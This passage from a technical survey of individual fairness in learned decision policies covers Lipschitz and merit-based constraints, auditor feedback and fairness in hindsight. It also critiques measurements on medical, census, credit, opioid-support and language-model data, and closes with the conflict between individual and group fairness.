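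Many real populations may be easier than this. In simulations with four features and symmetric populations, regret grew at roughly the √T rate, probably because the best borderline probability was 1/2 everywhere. When Xue and colleagues made that probability vary along the boundary, regret grew like T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3). A lender that fixed the borderline probability at 1/2 would accept a small permanent loss, but it should avoid the problem because it would need to learn only the reward coefficients.

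### When a fair policy explores by itself

After the coin flips, the algorithm never tries an action it believes to be worse just to learn about it. Without the fairness constraint, a lender that avoided such experiments could get stuck with too strict a rule, like the bank that trained only on its own records. Under the constraint, people near the boundary keep some chance of both actions, and this randomness serves as exploration. The lender continues to see repayments from both sides of the boundary, and because the reward is linear, these cases also improve its estimates for everyone else.

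This works only if some people score near the boundary. Suppose half the applicants score 0.3, half score 0.7, and the boundary is at 0.5. With L = 4, the two groups are far enough apart that the best fair policy always refuses the first and always approves the second, so the lender learns nothing more about lending to the first group.

For such populations, Xue and colleagues combine the constraint with a form of UCB. At each update, the algorithm computes a range of plausible coefficients for each action. Each range has 2(d + 1) corners, so two actions give 4(d + 1)² pairs of corners, or 100 pairs with four features. The algorithm solves the linear program for each pair and uses the fair policy with the highest possible reward. An action with uncertain rewards can have a high estimated reward under some of these pairs, so the lender keeps trying it. Regret grows at the same rate as before,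 up to logarithmic factors. The lender can therefore be optimistic about rewards and still satisfy the constraint, as long as it doesn't turn its optimistic estimates into a sharp cut-off.

### Never favouring the worse applicant

Another notion of individual fairness is based on merit. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) requires that a learner never give one option a higher probability than another unless its expected reward is higher. The options are typically applicants from different groups competing for the same place. The requirement must hold in all rounds at once, with high probability.

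Suppose two applicants compete for one loan. Their repayment probabilities are 0.71 and 0.69, and the Lipschitz constraint allows their chances of getting the loan to differ by up to 0.05.

| Chance of the stronger applicant | Chance of the weaker applicant | Merit-based rule | Lipschitz constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Allowed | Allowed |
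| 0.48 | 0.52 | Forbidden | Allowed |

The merit-based rule prevents a weaker applicant from being favoured over a stronger one, but it allows a tiny difference in merit to decide who is chosen. The Lipschitz constraint prevents this, but it permits a small preference for the weaker applicant. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, point out that such a preference can be deliberate, since a university may want to favour disadvantaged students even if it expects them to get somewhat lower grades. The merit-based rule forbids this if merit is defined as expected grades.

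The two notions also reduce profit at different times. The most profitable policy always satisfies the merit-based rule, so a lender that already knows everyone's merit loses nothing by following it. A lender that is still learning has to give two applicants equal chances until it is confident which one is better. If their repayment probabilities are 0.71 and 0.69, the 95% confidence intervals would typically overlap until the lender had made about 8,000 loans to each kind of applicant.

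With more groups, the lender may have to wait before favoring one over another, even when it is sure which is better. Suppose the confidence intervals for three groups' repayment probabilities are 0.60–0.68, 0.66–0.74 and 0.72–0.80. The third group is clearly better than the first. But the second might be as good as either of them, so it must have the same chance as each, which makes all three chances equal. Joseph and colleagues prove that with k groups, any fair algorithm may need on the order of k³ rounds to do substantially better than chance, compared with k for ordinary UCB. When merit depends on a person meeting every condition on an unknown list, the delay can grow exponentially with the number of features.

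Jabbari and colleagues extend the rule to decisions that affect the future, defining merit as the long-run reward of an action. They prove that a fair algorithm can take time exponential in the number of states to come close to the best policy. Their example is a chain of states, which could represent a firm that chooses each round between a familiar and an unfamiliar way of recruiting. The unfamiliar way moves the firm one state along the chain, and the familiar way returns it to the start. Every state before the last gives a reward of 0.5, and the last gives either 0.5 or 1.

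Until the firm reaches the last state, it can't know whether the two actions differ in value, so it has to choose between them with equal probability at every step. With 20 states, it must choose the unfamiliar way of recruiting 19 times in a row, which takes just over a million steps on average. A firm without the rule could get there in 19 steps by always recruiting in the unfamiliar way. The Lipschitz constraint would allow that policy, because its action distribution is the same in every state.

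Letting the firm slightly favour a worse action does not remove the exponential delay. Jabbari and colleagues instead let it favour an action whose long-run value is only slightly lower. Their algorithm for this weaker rule, Fair-E³, takes time polynomial in the number of states but still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on a reward one step later. They prove that this exponential dependence is unavoidable. At γ = 0.9 the exponent is about 10, so learning is slow even under the weaker rule for a firm that plans far ahead.

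The merit-based rule also permits some discrimination. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that a firm could always choose group A's candidate when that candidate is better, and toss a coin when group B's candidate is better. The firm would never favour a worse candidate, but it would treat the two groups very differently.

### When nobody can write down the metric

Xue and colleagues' algorithm needs the metric in advance. Gillen and colleagues instead assume a regulator who recognises unfair treatment but can't quantify similarity. In each round, k applicants arrive, and the lender assigns them probabilities and chooses one applicant. The regulator then names every pair whose probabilities were too far apart, without saying by how much.

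The lender assumes that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance with unknown weights. It guesses the distance between each pair and solves a linear program with these guesses as limits. Suppose it guesses 0.08 for a pair and uses the full gap. If the regulator objects, the true distance is below 0.08, and otherwise it is at least 0.08. If the lender uses a gap of 0.03 and hears no objection, it doesn't find out whether 0.08 was too high. This does little harm, because the 0.08 limit was not restricting the policy.

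A real regulator might miss some unfairly treated pairs, and people's judgements may not fit any formula. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) requires an auditor to report only one unfairly treated pair per round, if there is one. The distances between people need not obey the triangle inequality and can change between rounds.

The method turns each complaint into training data. If the auditor objects that two similar applicants have approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the lender adds C copies of the first applicant labeled "refuse" and C copies of the second labeled "approve". The expected number of errors on these copies is C × (0.9 + 0.8) = 1.7C, and it would fall to C if the two probabilities were equal. An ordinary learning algorithm that reduces its errors will therefore narrow the gap. C must be at least (k + 1)/ε, where k is the number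 of applicants per round and ε is the amount by which the auditor's tolerance exceeds that of the policies the lender is compared with. With 10 applicants per round and an ε of 0.05, each complaint adds at least 220 copies of each applicant.

This method doesn't fit lending because it requires the correct label of every applicant, including those the lender refused. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) covers the case where the lender sees labels only for people it approves. It also allows a panel of auditors to combine their views by any rule under which an extra objection never cancels the panel's complaint, such as a majority vote.

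| | Reported in each round | Outcomes the lender sees | Regret | Rounds with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen and colleagues | Every violating pair | The chosen applicant's | k²d² log T + d√T | k²d² log(d/ε) for violations above ε |
| Bechavod and colleagues | One violating pair | Everyone's | √T | √T |
| Bechavod | One violating pair, from a panel | Approved applicants' | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) |

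The regret and violation bounds omit constants and some logarithmic factors. Gillen and colleagues give the strongest fairness guarantee, because their bound on the number of violations above a fixed size doesn't grow with T. But its k²d² factor is already 2,500 with 10 applicants per round and 5 features. The guarantee for the most realistic feedback is the weakest. Its bound grows as T^(5/6), which is 100,000 over a million rounds, and halving the bound on the share of rounds with a violation takes 64 times as many rounds.

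If the data comes from a stable population, the lender can also average all the policies it has used. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this average is nearly fair for almost all random pairs. Both the excess gap and the share of pairs that exceed it shrink like T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as much data. Averaging protects future applicants but doesn't help the people whose treatment prompted the complaints.

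An auditor in any of these schemes has to see the approval probabilities, since single decisions reveal little about them. The auditor also compares only people who apply in the same round, so a lender that processed one applicant at a time would never receive a complaint, however unequal its decisions were over a month. The lender should audit applicants in large batches.

### Consistency with past decisions

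Gillen and colleagues compared people only within a round so that the lender could improve without being bound by choices it made before it knew anything. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, study a constraint that covers all applicants, whenever they apply. They assume a known metric and treat each decision as a number from 0 to 1, such as the size of a loan.

Suppose a bank enters a new market and doesn't know whether young people default more or less often than older ones. It gives its first applicant, who is 18, a medium-sized loan. It must then give every later 18-year-old the same amount, even after learning that they should get much more or much less. Gupta and Kamble prove that regret under this rule generally grows in proportion to the number of applicants, T, so the average loss per applicant never disappears.

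They therefore propose fairness in hindsight, which limits only how much worse a decision can be than earlier ones. If x_t is the decision at time t and c_t describes the applicant, the rule is

x_t ≥ x_s − K · d(c_t, c_s) for every earlier time s

where K plays the role of L. The bank may treat a new applicant better than similar people before them, but not much worse. Courts follow a related principle when they stand by precedent, and new laws seldom reopen old judgements.

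Cautious Fair Exploration gives everyone the same small loan ε until the data strongly favours one of a finite set of possible models. The algorithm then uses the best fair policy for that model, with ε as the minimum loan. A small ε causes little loss later, but it can slow learning if tiny loans rarely default, regardless of who receives them. If the information in each decision shrinks like ε^M, the best choice is ε = T^(−1/(M+1)), and regret grows like T^(M/(M+1)) log T. When M = 1 and there are T = 10,000 applicants, the bank starts with loans of 1% of the maximum.

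A lender can vary the probability of approval instead of the loan size. If it approves people with probability ε, it observes repayment for a share ε of them, so M is 1 and regret grows roughly like √T. The coin-flip algorithm would violate fairness in hindsight, because an applicant with a score of 0.1 has a 0.5 chance of approval at the start and may have no chance later.

Starting with low approval probabilities and only raising them protects later applicants but disadvantages earlier ones. A strong candidate who applies in the first month has a 1% chance of a loan and, under this rule, no grounds for complaint when someone identical gets one a year later. The lender also can't tighten its policy for the same kind of applicant if the economy deteriorates. A sensible compromise would be to let old decisions lapse after a fixed period and invite early applicants to reapply once the lender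 has learned enough to judge them properly.

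## What has been measured on real data?

Researchers have tested fair classifiers on hospital records, census data, credit scores, and data about law students and a support programme for people who take opioids. In most of these tests, they report group error rates, accuracy or the share of decisions that change. They hardly ever report how much the action distributions of similar people differ.

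### Screening patients for COVID-19

Yang and colleagues trained a Q-network to predict whether patients arriving at an emergency department had COVID-19. The network uses blood tests and vital signs, which hospitals collect within the first hour, and its output would determine whether a patient goes to a "COVID-free" or a "COVID-suspected" area. The training and validation data came from 18,687 patients in Oxford, of whom 2,083 were infected. The test data came from 38,964 patients at three other hospital trusts, in Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire.

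The reward for a correct decision is inversely proportional to the size of the patient's ethnic group. The penalty for a wrong decision depends only on whether the patient is infected, and it is larger for infected patients because they are rarer. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) lists 17,387 White and 51 Chinese patients in Oxford during the second wave. If the group rewards are scaled to form a vector of length 1, a correct decision earns about 0.98 for a Chinese patient and 0.003 for a White patient.

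The real incentive is much less lopsided, because it depends on the difference between the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. The penalty is about 0.99 for missing an infection and 0.12 for a false alarm. For an infected patient, the difference is about 1.97 if the patient is Chinese and 0.99 if the patient is White, a factor of two. For an uninfected patient, it is 1.10 if the patient is Chinese and 0.13 if the patient is White, a factor of nearly nine. So the fairness weights do more to prevent false alarms in small groups than to prevent missed infections.

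An episode ends when the network misses an infected patient, which the paper calls misclassifying the "minority class" (the term doesn't refer to ethnic minorities). This rule probably has little effect, because a reward counts for only a tenth as much with each step of delay. Ending an episode early therefore loses at most 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.11, times the largest possible reward.

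After training, Yang and colleagues chose a cut-off that would detect about 90% of infections. They calculated the share of infected patients detected in each ethnic group and took the standard deviation of these shares, so 0 would mean equal detection rates. The table compares their method with the same kind of network without fairness weights, an ordinary supervised network, and adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's ethnicity from the first one's output.

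| Spread in detection rates | With fairness weights | Without them | Supervised network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| Birmingham | 0.057 | 0.155 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.059 | below 0.001 |

The Birmingham result may depend on a single patient. The hospital's data included only 41 Chinese patients, and at its overall infection rate of 4.3%, about two of them would have been infected. Suppose there were exactly two, and the network detected 88% of infections in each of the other three groups. The spread would be about 0.05 if it identified both infected Chinese patients and about 0.16 if it missed one. These are very close to the two reported values, which were given without confidence intervals.

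The supervised network, which had no fairness weights, also had a spread of only 0.069 in Birmingham. Most of the apparent gain there comes from the unweighted Q-network's poor performance.

The fairness weights didn't make the Q-network less accurate, but supervised learning was more accurate. One measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Its mean over the three hospitals was 0.869 with the weights, 0.857 without them, and 0.887 for the best comparator, a supervised network with weights for ethnicity. The difference in false alarms was larger. In Birmingham, the fair Q-network correctly cleared 57.4% of uninfected patients and the supervised network cleared 72.5%. Among 10,000 uninfected patients, the fair Q-network would send about 1,500 more to the COVID-suspected area than the supervised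 network would.

The same method did somewhat better at reducing differences between hospitals, where the groups were larger. On 14,585 patients from all four trusts, the weights reduced the spread in detection rates from 0.035 to 0.010. Weighted XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.014 with fewer false alarms. In a third test, on discharge from American intensive care units, the weights reduced the spread between ethnic groups from 0.052 to 0.032, and a weighted supervised network did equally well. These results give little reason to choose reinforcement learning for this task.

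### What a test on similar patients would need

None of these numbers measures how differently the classifier treats two similar patients. The final classifier has a fixed cut-off, so two patients with almost identical blood tests can fall on opposite sides of it and have a gap of 1 between their action distributions, regardless of how much its results differ between ethnic groups.

To test individual fairness, doctors would first have to decide how far apart two patients are for the purpose of screening. For example, they might give a lot of weight to a small difference in temperature and ignore the brand of blood analyser. An auditor could then compare the network's output probabilities for every pair of patients in the test data, and report the share of pairs that differ by more than the limit allows and the largest excess. Changing a patient's recorded ethnicity would not change the output,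 because the network uses only blood tests and vital signs. The auditor would instead have to estimate what the patient's results would have been in another group, or match patients from different groups whom doctors consider equally likely to be infected.

The fixed cut-off would almost certainly fail such a test. A stochastic policy could pass, but a hospital might reasonably refuse to let chance decide who waits among infected patients. The hospital could instead give borderline patients a second test.

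### Imposing the limit on census and job records

Xue and colleagues impose the limit on every pair directly. They ran their algorithm on two public datasets. Adult contains 43,303 American census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Jobs contains 73,462 job applicants' records, and the task is to predict whether the person is employed. The algorithm labels one record at a time and receives the usual reward of 1 or 0.

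Each experiment was repeated 50 times, with the records in a different random order each time. The table gives the average accuracy over 32,768 rounds, including the coin tosses at the start.

| | L = 0.25 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 74.31% | 76.76% |
| Jobs | 54.01% | 57.47% |

Loosening the limit by a factor of 16 improved accuracy by only 2.45 percentage points on Adult and 3.46 on Jobs. These small gains are weak evidence that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, because a policy that always predicts the more common label satisfies the constraint for every L. The algorithm's accuracy should also be compared with that policy's.

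About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting the lower income is right about 75% of the time. The algorithm guesses at random for 1,244 rounds and is right in half of them. Excluding those rounds, its accuracy is about 75.3% with the strict constraint (L = 0.25), barely above that baseline, and 77.8% with the loose one (L = 4), less than three points above it. On Jobs, the corresponding accuracies are about 54.2% and 57.8%. Always predicting the more common label would be right at least half the time, so the algorithm beats that baseline by at most about 4 points at L = 0.25 and 8 at L = 4.

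Fairness seems to reduce accuracy only slightly here, partly because the policies' accuracy is low to begin with. The experiment on real data also has no unconstrained policy, so it measures only the accuracy lost by tightening L from 4 to 0.25. The loss relative to an unconstrained policy could be larger.

Another limitation is that the feedback is easier to learn from than a lender's. With only two labels, the algorithm could have learned the reward for each label from every record.

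### A metric made of three principal components

The pairwise limit is meaningful only if its measure of distance is, and the measure used in these experiments is hard to defend. Xue and colleagues turn each category, such as an occupation or a race, into a separate yes-or-no feature, which gives 46 features for Adult and 21 for Jobs. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which people vary most, and keep the first three. They rescale each combination to run from 0 to 1 and add up the three differences between two people to get the distance.

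This method finds the features that vary together, whether or not they matter to the decision. Adult's features include race, sex and a survey weight, which indicates how many people in the population a record represents. Jobs includes gender and an indicator of mental health. If any of these features affects the three components, two people who differ only in that feature are a nonzero distance apart, and the policy may treat them differently. Suppose changing a person's race moves the components by 0.1 in total. With L = 4, the policy could approve one version of the person's record with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3.

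The opposite error is also possible. Two people may differ in education or working hours mainly along the combinations that the analysis discards. The distance between them would then be almost 0, and the policy would have to treat them almost identically for no good reason. This may also explain some of the low accuracy, since the policy can't use the information that the three components leave out.

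The rescaling also affects what L means. It uses the lowest and highest values in a sample of a tenth of the records, so one extreme person can make everyone else's rescaled values much closer together. The same L then allows much smaller gaps between ordinary people's action distributions. An L of 1 on Adult is therefore not meaningfully equivalent to an L of 1 on Jobs.

Xue and colleagues note that their method works with other distances, including ones that weight features by relevance. A better experiment would use all the features to predict rewards but leave race and sex out of the metric. It would also report how much each person's probability changes when only race or sex is edited, which would be informative even to readers who dispute the metric.

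### Credit scores and law students

In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili report the largest gap between two people per unit of distance. They compute their random thresholds with a linear program rather than reinforcement learning, but the result is a stochastic policy of the same form. They check every pair in the test data, which takes much longer than finding the policy.

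Their first dataset has 5,000 artificial people, generated from the published credit-score distributions of Black and non-Hispanic White Americans. The second has 18,692 real law students, and the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam. In both cases the researchers calculate how people would respond to the threshold, and nobody in the data actually tried to raise a score.

The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed positives and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. L is the cap on the density of the random threshold.

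| | Policy | Largest gap per unit of distance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Fixed threshold | 4.42 | 0.986 |
| | Random, L = 1 | 1.00 | 0.986 |
| | Random, L = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.975 |
| Law students | Fixed threshold | 3.16 | 0.680 |
| | Random, L = 1 | 0.56 | 0.587 |
| | Random, L = 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.545 |

On credit scores, using a random threshold with L = 0.1 lowers F1 by only 0.011, even though the threshold has to vary over a range of at least 10 points. But the data is generated, and its scores separate good and bad borrowers almost perfectly, which no real lender can expect.

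The law students are a harder and more realistic case. Even the loosest cap reduces F1 by 0.093. The threshold applies to an estimate of final grades, measured in standard deviations, so L = 1 spreads the threshold over at least one standard deviation, a range that may include a large share of students. If the reported F1 is the average of the scores for passing and failing students, which Zuo and Khalili use to choose their fixed thresholds, predicting the same result for everybody could score up to 0.5. The strictest policy scores 0.545, which isn't much better.

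The large ratios for the fixed thresholds are less informative than they seem, because they depend on which people are in the test data. When a fixed rule approves one person and refuses another, the gap in probability is 1, so the largest ratio is 1 divided by the distance between the closest such pair. A ratio of 4.42 means that this pair was about 0.23 apart. With more people in the test data, the closest pair would usually be closer and the ratio higher, even with the same rule. In another of the paper's experiments, the ratio averaged 21.6 over the random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 25.9. But the density cap limits the ratios for the random policies however many people there are.

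Individual fairness didn't reliably reduce differences between groups. The difference in approval rates between Black and White applicants was 0.355 with the fixed threshold and with the random one at L = 0.1. Among law students, the difference between racial groups rose from 0.443 to 0.476 at L = 1, then fell to 0.350 at L = 0.3.

When Zuo and Khalili also limited the group difference, they let each group have its own distribution of thresholds. On credit scores, this reduced the difference in approval rates to 0.050, with an F1 of 0.756, while the largest gap per unit of distance stayed at 1. However, the distance includes race. If race is coded as 0 or 1, a Black and a White applicant with the same credit score are at distance 1, so the largest gap per unit of distance could stay at 1 even if the lender always approved one and always refused the other.

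### Support for people who take opioids

Zhang and colleagues tested quantile matching on records from the opioid study, PowerED, which followed 207 patients. Each week for 12 weeks, a program chose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a live counsellor. The policies they trained on these records use weekly reports of pain and of how much it interferes with daily life. The reward is 7 minus the patient's self-reported risk score for medication misuse.

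For each policy, the researchers estimated what patients would have reported if they had been in the other group and counted the decisions that changed. They trained on 80% of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated the analysis 50 times.

| Share of decisions that change | Policy that uses the attribute | Policy that ignores it | Wang and colleagues' method | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
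| Education | 45% | 17% | 14% | 11% |
| Ethnicity | 46% | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Sex | 66% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Age | 35% | 13% | 10% | 10% |

Removing the attribute from the inputs accounted for most of the reduction in the changes. Quantile matching reduced them further for education, ethnicity and age, but for sex it did slightly worse than removing the attribute alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with the reported pain, so errors in estimating the counterfactuals outweigh any benefit from matching.

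These percentages are the share of decisions that change, which here equals the average total variation distance between the action distributions for a patient and the counterfactual. The trained policies always take the action with the highest estimated value, so each distance is either 0 or 1. At 10%, a patient would get a different kind of call in 1.2 of the 12 weeks on average, though the changes could be concentrated on a few patients.

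The estimated benefits of the policies barely differ. The best policy's total discounted reward was about 57, only 0.3 to 0.5 higher than that of choosing calls at random. Each week counts for 10% less than the week before, so this equals an improvement of 0.03 to 0.05 points a week on the risk scale. The results varied between repetitions by more than this difference. Choosing at random is perfectly fair, so a sceptical hospital could question whether to use a trained policy.

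These shares depend on counterfactuals from the researchers' own matching procedure. The researchers also tested the methods in an artificial environment that imitates the PowerED data, where they knew the true counterfactuals. Apart from random choice, their method was the fairest there for education, sex and age. For ethnicity, however, 9.1% of its decisions changed, compared with 8.3% for a policy that ignored ethnicity and 5.3% for a simpler method that matches percentiles separately in each week. On the real data, 20% of the simpler method's decisions had appeared to change, twice the share for the researchers' method. The artificial environment may not imitate the patients well, but this reversal is a reason to distrust the real-data ranking for ethnicity.

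How much quantile matching reduces reward is clearer in the artificial environment. The policy that used the attribute earned more reward than random choice, and the quantile-matching policy kept 70% of that improvement when the attribute was ethnicity, 78% for age, 86% for education and 93% for sex.

A larger study, which followed 1,565 American medical interns for 26 weeks, showed smaller differences. The decision each week was whether to send an intern a phone notification to improve their mood. Switching an intern's sex changed 14% of decisions under a policy that used sex, 7% under one that ignored it, 6% under quantile matching and 5% under Wang and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues estimated these counterfactuals with a model trained on separate interns, which makes this comparison more trustworthy than the one for opioids.

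### Language models and swapped details

A language model is also a stochastic policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers commonly improve its answers with reinforcement learning, using a second network, the reward model, to score them. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied whether this training makes a model treat people differently. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, as it might in a medical question.

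Standard training improved the answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. One cause is the reward model, which gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a White or male person.

The training algorithm, GRPO, can't correct this by itself because it never compares the answers to the two prompts in a pair. It generates several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt. If the reward model gives higher scores to a warm tone for women and a direct list for men, GRPO will train the language model to write differently for each.

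Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. The one closest to the Lipschitz constraint penalizes differences between the next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This also penalizes harmless differences, such as "he" and "she", so the other three work with rewards. The most elaborate takes the answers written for a man, changes the gendered words, and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. It uses one prompt for both sets because a reward model's scores for different prompts have no common scale. If the average scores differ, the algorithm adjusts the model to bring them together. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences while preserving overall quality, and that the model still adapted its answers when the demographic information was relevant.

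Two groups can receive the same average score but different distributions of scores. For example, a model could give every woman a mediocre answer, while giving men an excellent answer half the time and a terrible one the other half. Swapping details also leaves proxies unchanged, just as editing one field in a loan file does.

Other researchers work on parts of the same problem. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) constrains the reward model itself, so that it matches human preferences equally well for different groups. In hiring, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examines how language models allocate opportunities, and relates one of its measures to individual fairness. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a test where language models write neutral CVs and then add one demographic detail at a time, leaving the qualifications unchanged.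 An employer could repeat this test whenever it retrains its matching program, while repeating a traditional field experiment that often would be too expensive.

None of these designs directly measures how much reinforcement learning changes a person's chance of a favourable decision. A researcher could measure this by giving a model the same loan file under two names and recording the probability of "approve" before and after the training. If the model answers immediately, the researcher can read the probability from its output. If it reasons first, the decision depends on the reasoning it happens to produce, so the researcher needs hundreds of answers per file for a useful estimate.

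### Comparing the measurements

| Study | Who is compared | What is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Ethnic groups or hospitals | Spread in error rates |
| Xue and colleagues | All pairs, through a built-in limit | Accuracy at each L |
| Zuo and Khalili | All pairs in the test data | Largest gap in probability per unit of distance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each person and an estimated counterfactual | Share of decisions that change |
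| Demir and colleagues | Prompts that differ in race or gender | Difference in the quality of answers |

Several of the main results are 0.1 or less, but they measure different things and can't be ranked against each other. The COVID-19 classifier's 0.057 is a standard deviation between groups, the credit-score policy's 0.10 is a maximum slope, and the opioid policy's 0.10 is an average over weekly decisions. The lender with online and phone applicants would score a perfect 0 on the standard deviation between groups, despite the gap of 0.7 between similar people.

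Bian and colleagues came closest to directly measuring individual fairness after reinforcement learning, in a test on Belgian insurance customers, but they compared only edited copies of the same file. The tests of the random thresholds compared different people, but those policies came from a linear program rather than reinforcement learning, and the similarity metric included race.

A more convincing experiment could use existing data. Researchers could train a stochastic policy on the law-school records and hide the exam results of the students it rejects. They could then publish a similarity metric that excludes race and sex, and report accuracy alongside the largest and average excess gaps among students not used in training.

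## What inequalities does the constraint leave in place?

A policy can satisfy the Lipschitz constraint for every pair of people and still approve one group far more often than another. It can also give two people the same decision even if that decision helps one of them much less than the other. Over several decisions, small gaps that the constraint allows can grow into large ones.

### Consistent decisions, unequal group rates

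Suppose a lender's applicants all score either 0.3 or 0.7, and the distance between two people is the difference in their scores. In group A, 80% of applicants score 0.7, and in group B only 20% do. With L = 2, the approval probabilities at the two scores may differ by up to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the lender can approve people at 0.7 with probability 0.9 and people at 0.3 with probability 0.1. Applicants with the same score then have the same chance of approval whatever their group, but the approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% in group A and 26% in group B.

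Dwork and colleagues showed that this difference is at most L times the earth mover's distance between the groups. Here, that distance is the smallest average distance that group A's members would have to move to have the same scores as group B's. In the example, 60% of group A would have to move by 0.4, so the earth mover's distance is 0.24. L times this is 0.48, exactly the difference between 74% and 26%.

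The limit follows from pairing each member of group A with a member of group B so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The approval probabilities in each pair differ by at most L times the distance between the two people. The difference between the group rates is the average of these differences, so it is at most L times the average distance. Dwork and colleagues also prove that some fair policy reaches the limit if d obeys the triangle inequality and L · d never exceeds 1. The constraint therefore guarantees nearly equal group rates only when the groups are similar.

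A hostile lender could satisfy the constraint and still drive away most of a minority. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a minority. Ninety of them have low credit scores, as do 90 of the 900 people in the majority. The lender shows a good loan offer to people with high scores and a worse one to the rest. If it replaces the worse offer with an insulting message, it drives away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority, without treating any two people with similar scores differently.

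A smaller L would narrow the difference between groups, but it would also limit differences within each group. To keep the rates in the first example within 5 percentage points, L would have to be about 0.2. Applicants at 0.3 and 0.7 could then differ in approval probability by at most 0.08, even within the same group.

### Forcing the rates to match

Also requiring equal approval rates across groups can make the policy useless to the lender. In the example, people with the same score must have the same chance of approval, so the group rates can be equal only if that chance is the same for both scores. If the groups are the same size and approving someone earns their score minus 0.5, the lender's expected gain falls from 0.08 per applicant to 0.

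Dwork and colleagues propose keeping the pairwise limit within each group and relaxing it between groups. The lender first matches each member of group B with a mix of people in group A. The matches must cover group A evenly, be as close as possible on average, and be similar for similar members of group B. The lender then solves the linear program for group A alone and gives each member of group B the average approval probability of their matches.

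In the example, the lender matches group B's applicants at 0.7 with group A's applicants at 0.7. It matches each group B applicant at 0.3 with a mix of group A applicants, one-quarter at 0.3 and three-quarters at 0.7. If group A's approval probabilities stay at 0.1 and 0.9, a group B applicant at 0.3 has an approval probability of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70, and both groups have an approval rate of 74%.

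The lender's gain falls to 0.032 per applicant, 40% of what it was. Pairwise fairness also suffers greatly, since a group A applicant with a score of 0.3 has a 0.1 chance of a loan and a group B applicant with the same score has a 0.7 chance. Dwork and colleagues prove that if we take each group B member's largest excess gap with anyone in group A, the average of these gaps is at most L times the average distance between people and their matches, which is 0.48 here.

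The lender could instead drop all comparisons between the groups, but then it could meet the target by approving the weakest members of group B. The matching discourages this because it pairs strong applicants with strong applicants.

A quota can violate pairwise fairness even when the groups are equally able. Dwork and Ilvento describe a case where one group is five times as large as the other and half the places must go to the smaller group. With 20 places and groups of 10 and 50, all 10 members of the smaller group get a place, but only 10 of the 50 others do. At least one pair of equally able people must then have chances of getting a place that differ by 0.8 or more.

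### Do individual and group fairness really conflict?

Individual and group fairness are often mathematically incompatible, according to Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*. Suppose a model's predictions are higher for one group, and a designer adjusts them as little as possible to make them independent of group membership. The adjustment has to depend on the group, so two people from different groups with the same original prediction can end up with different adjusted predictions. Taturyan and colleagues show that both kinds of fairness can be written as stability under changes to the data, but this shared form doesn't mean one policy can satisfy both.

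Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the principles behind the two kinds of fairness don't conflict. He imagines an employer who adjusts a model that favours men, and a rejected man who complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns argues that such disputes depend on unstated assumptions about where the unfairness comes from. For example, if the qualifications on file understate what the women can do, the women were stronger candidates than they appeared, and treating similar people alike requires the adjustment.

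He also connects the principles through luck egalitarianism, the view that people shouldn't be worse off because of bad luck. In a passage quoted in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), he says that removing luck from a decision implies making it consistently.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. In the lending example, the conflict between equal rates and the pairwise limits follows from arithmetic once a metric is fixed. Binns's argument is relevant to choosing the metric. If group B's scores understate its members' ability to repay, the metric needs the same adjustment as in the argument for affirmative action, and equal rates would then violate fewer pairwise limits. Dwork and colleagues suggest the smallest adjustment that brings the groups close together.

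But if group B's applicants at 0.3 do repay less often, a new metric won't make their loans safer, even if past injustice is why they repay less. Approving more of them would lead to more defaults, which would damage the borrowers' credit. Cheaper loans or grants might help them more than a higher approval rate.

### Equal decisions, unequal benefits

A government could admit everyone to a job training programme with the same probability and still leave some people much less likely to find work. As Bian and colleagues point out, some participants can't easily travel to the course or have children to look after. They therefore distinguish action fairness from outcome fairness. Action fairness is the attribute-editing test with no tolerance: changing only a person's group must leave every action's probability the same. For people in groups s and s′ with the same other features x, outcome fairness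 requires

E(R | s, x) = E(R | s′, x)

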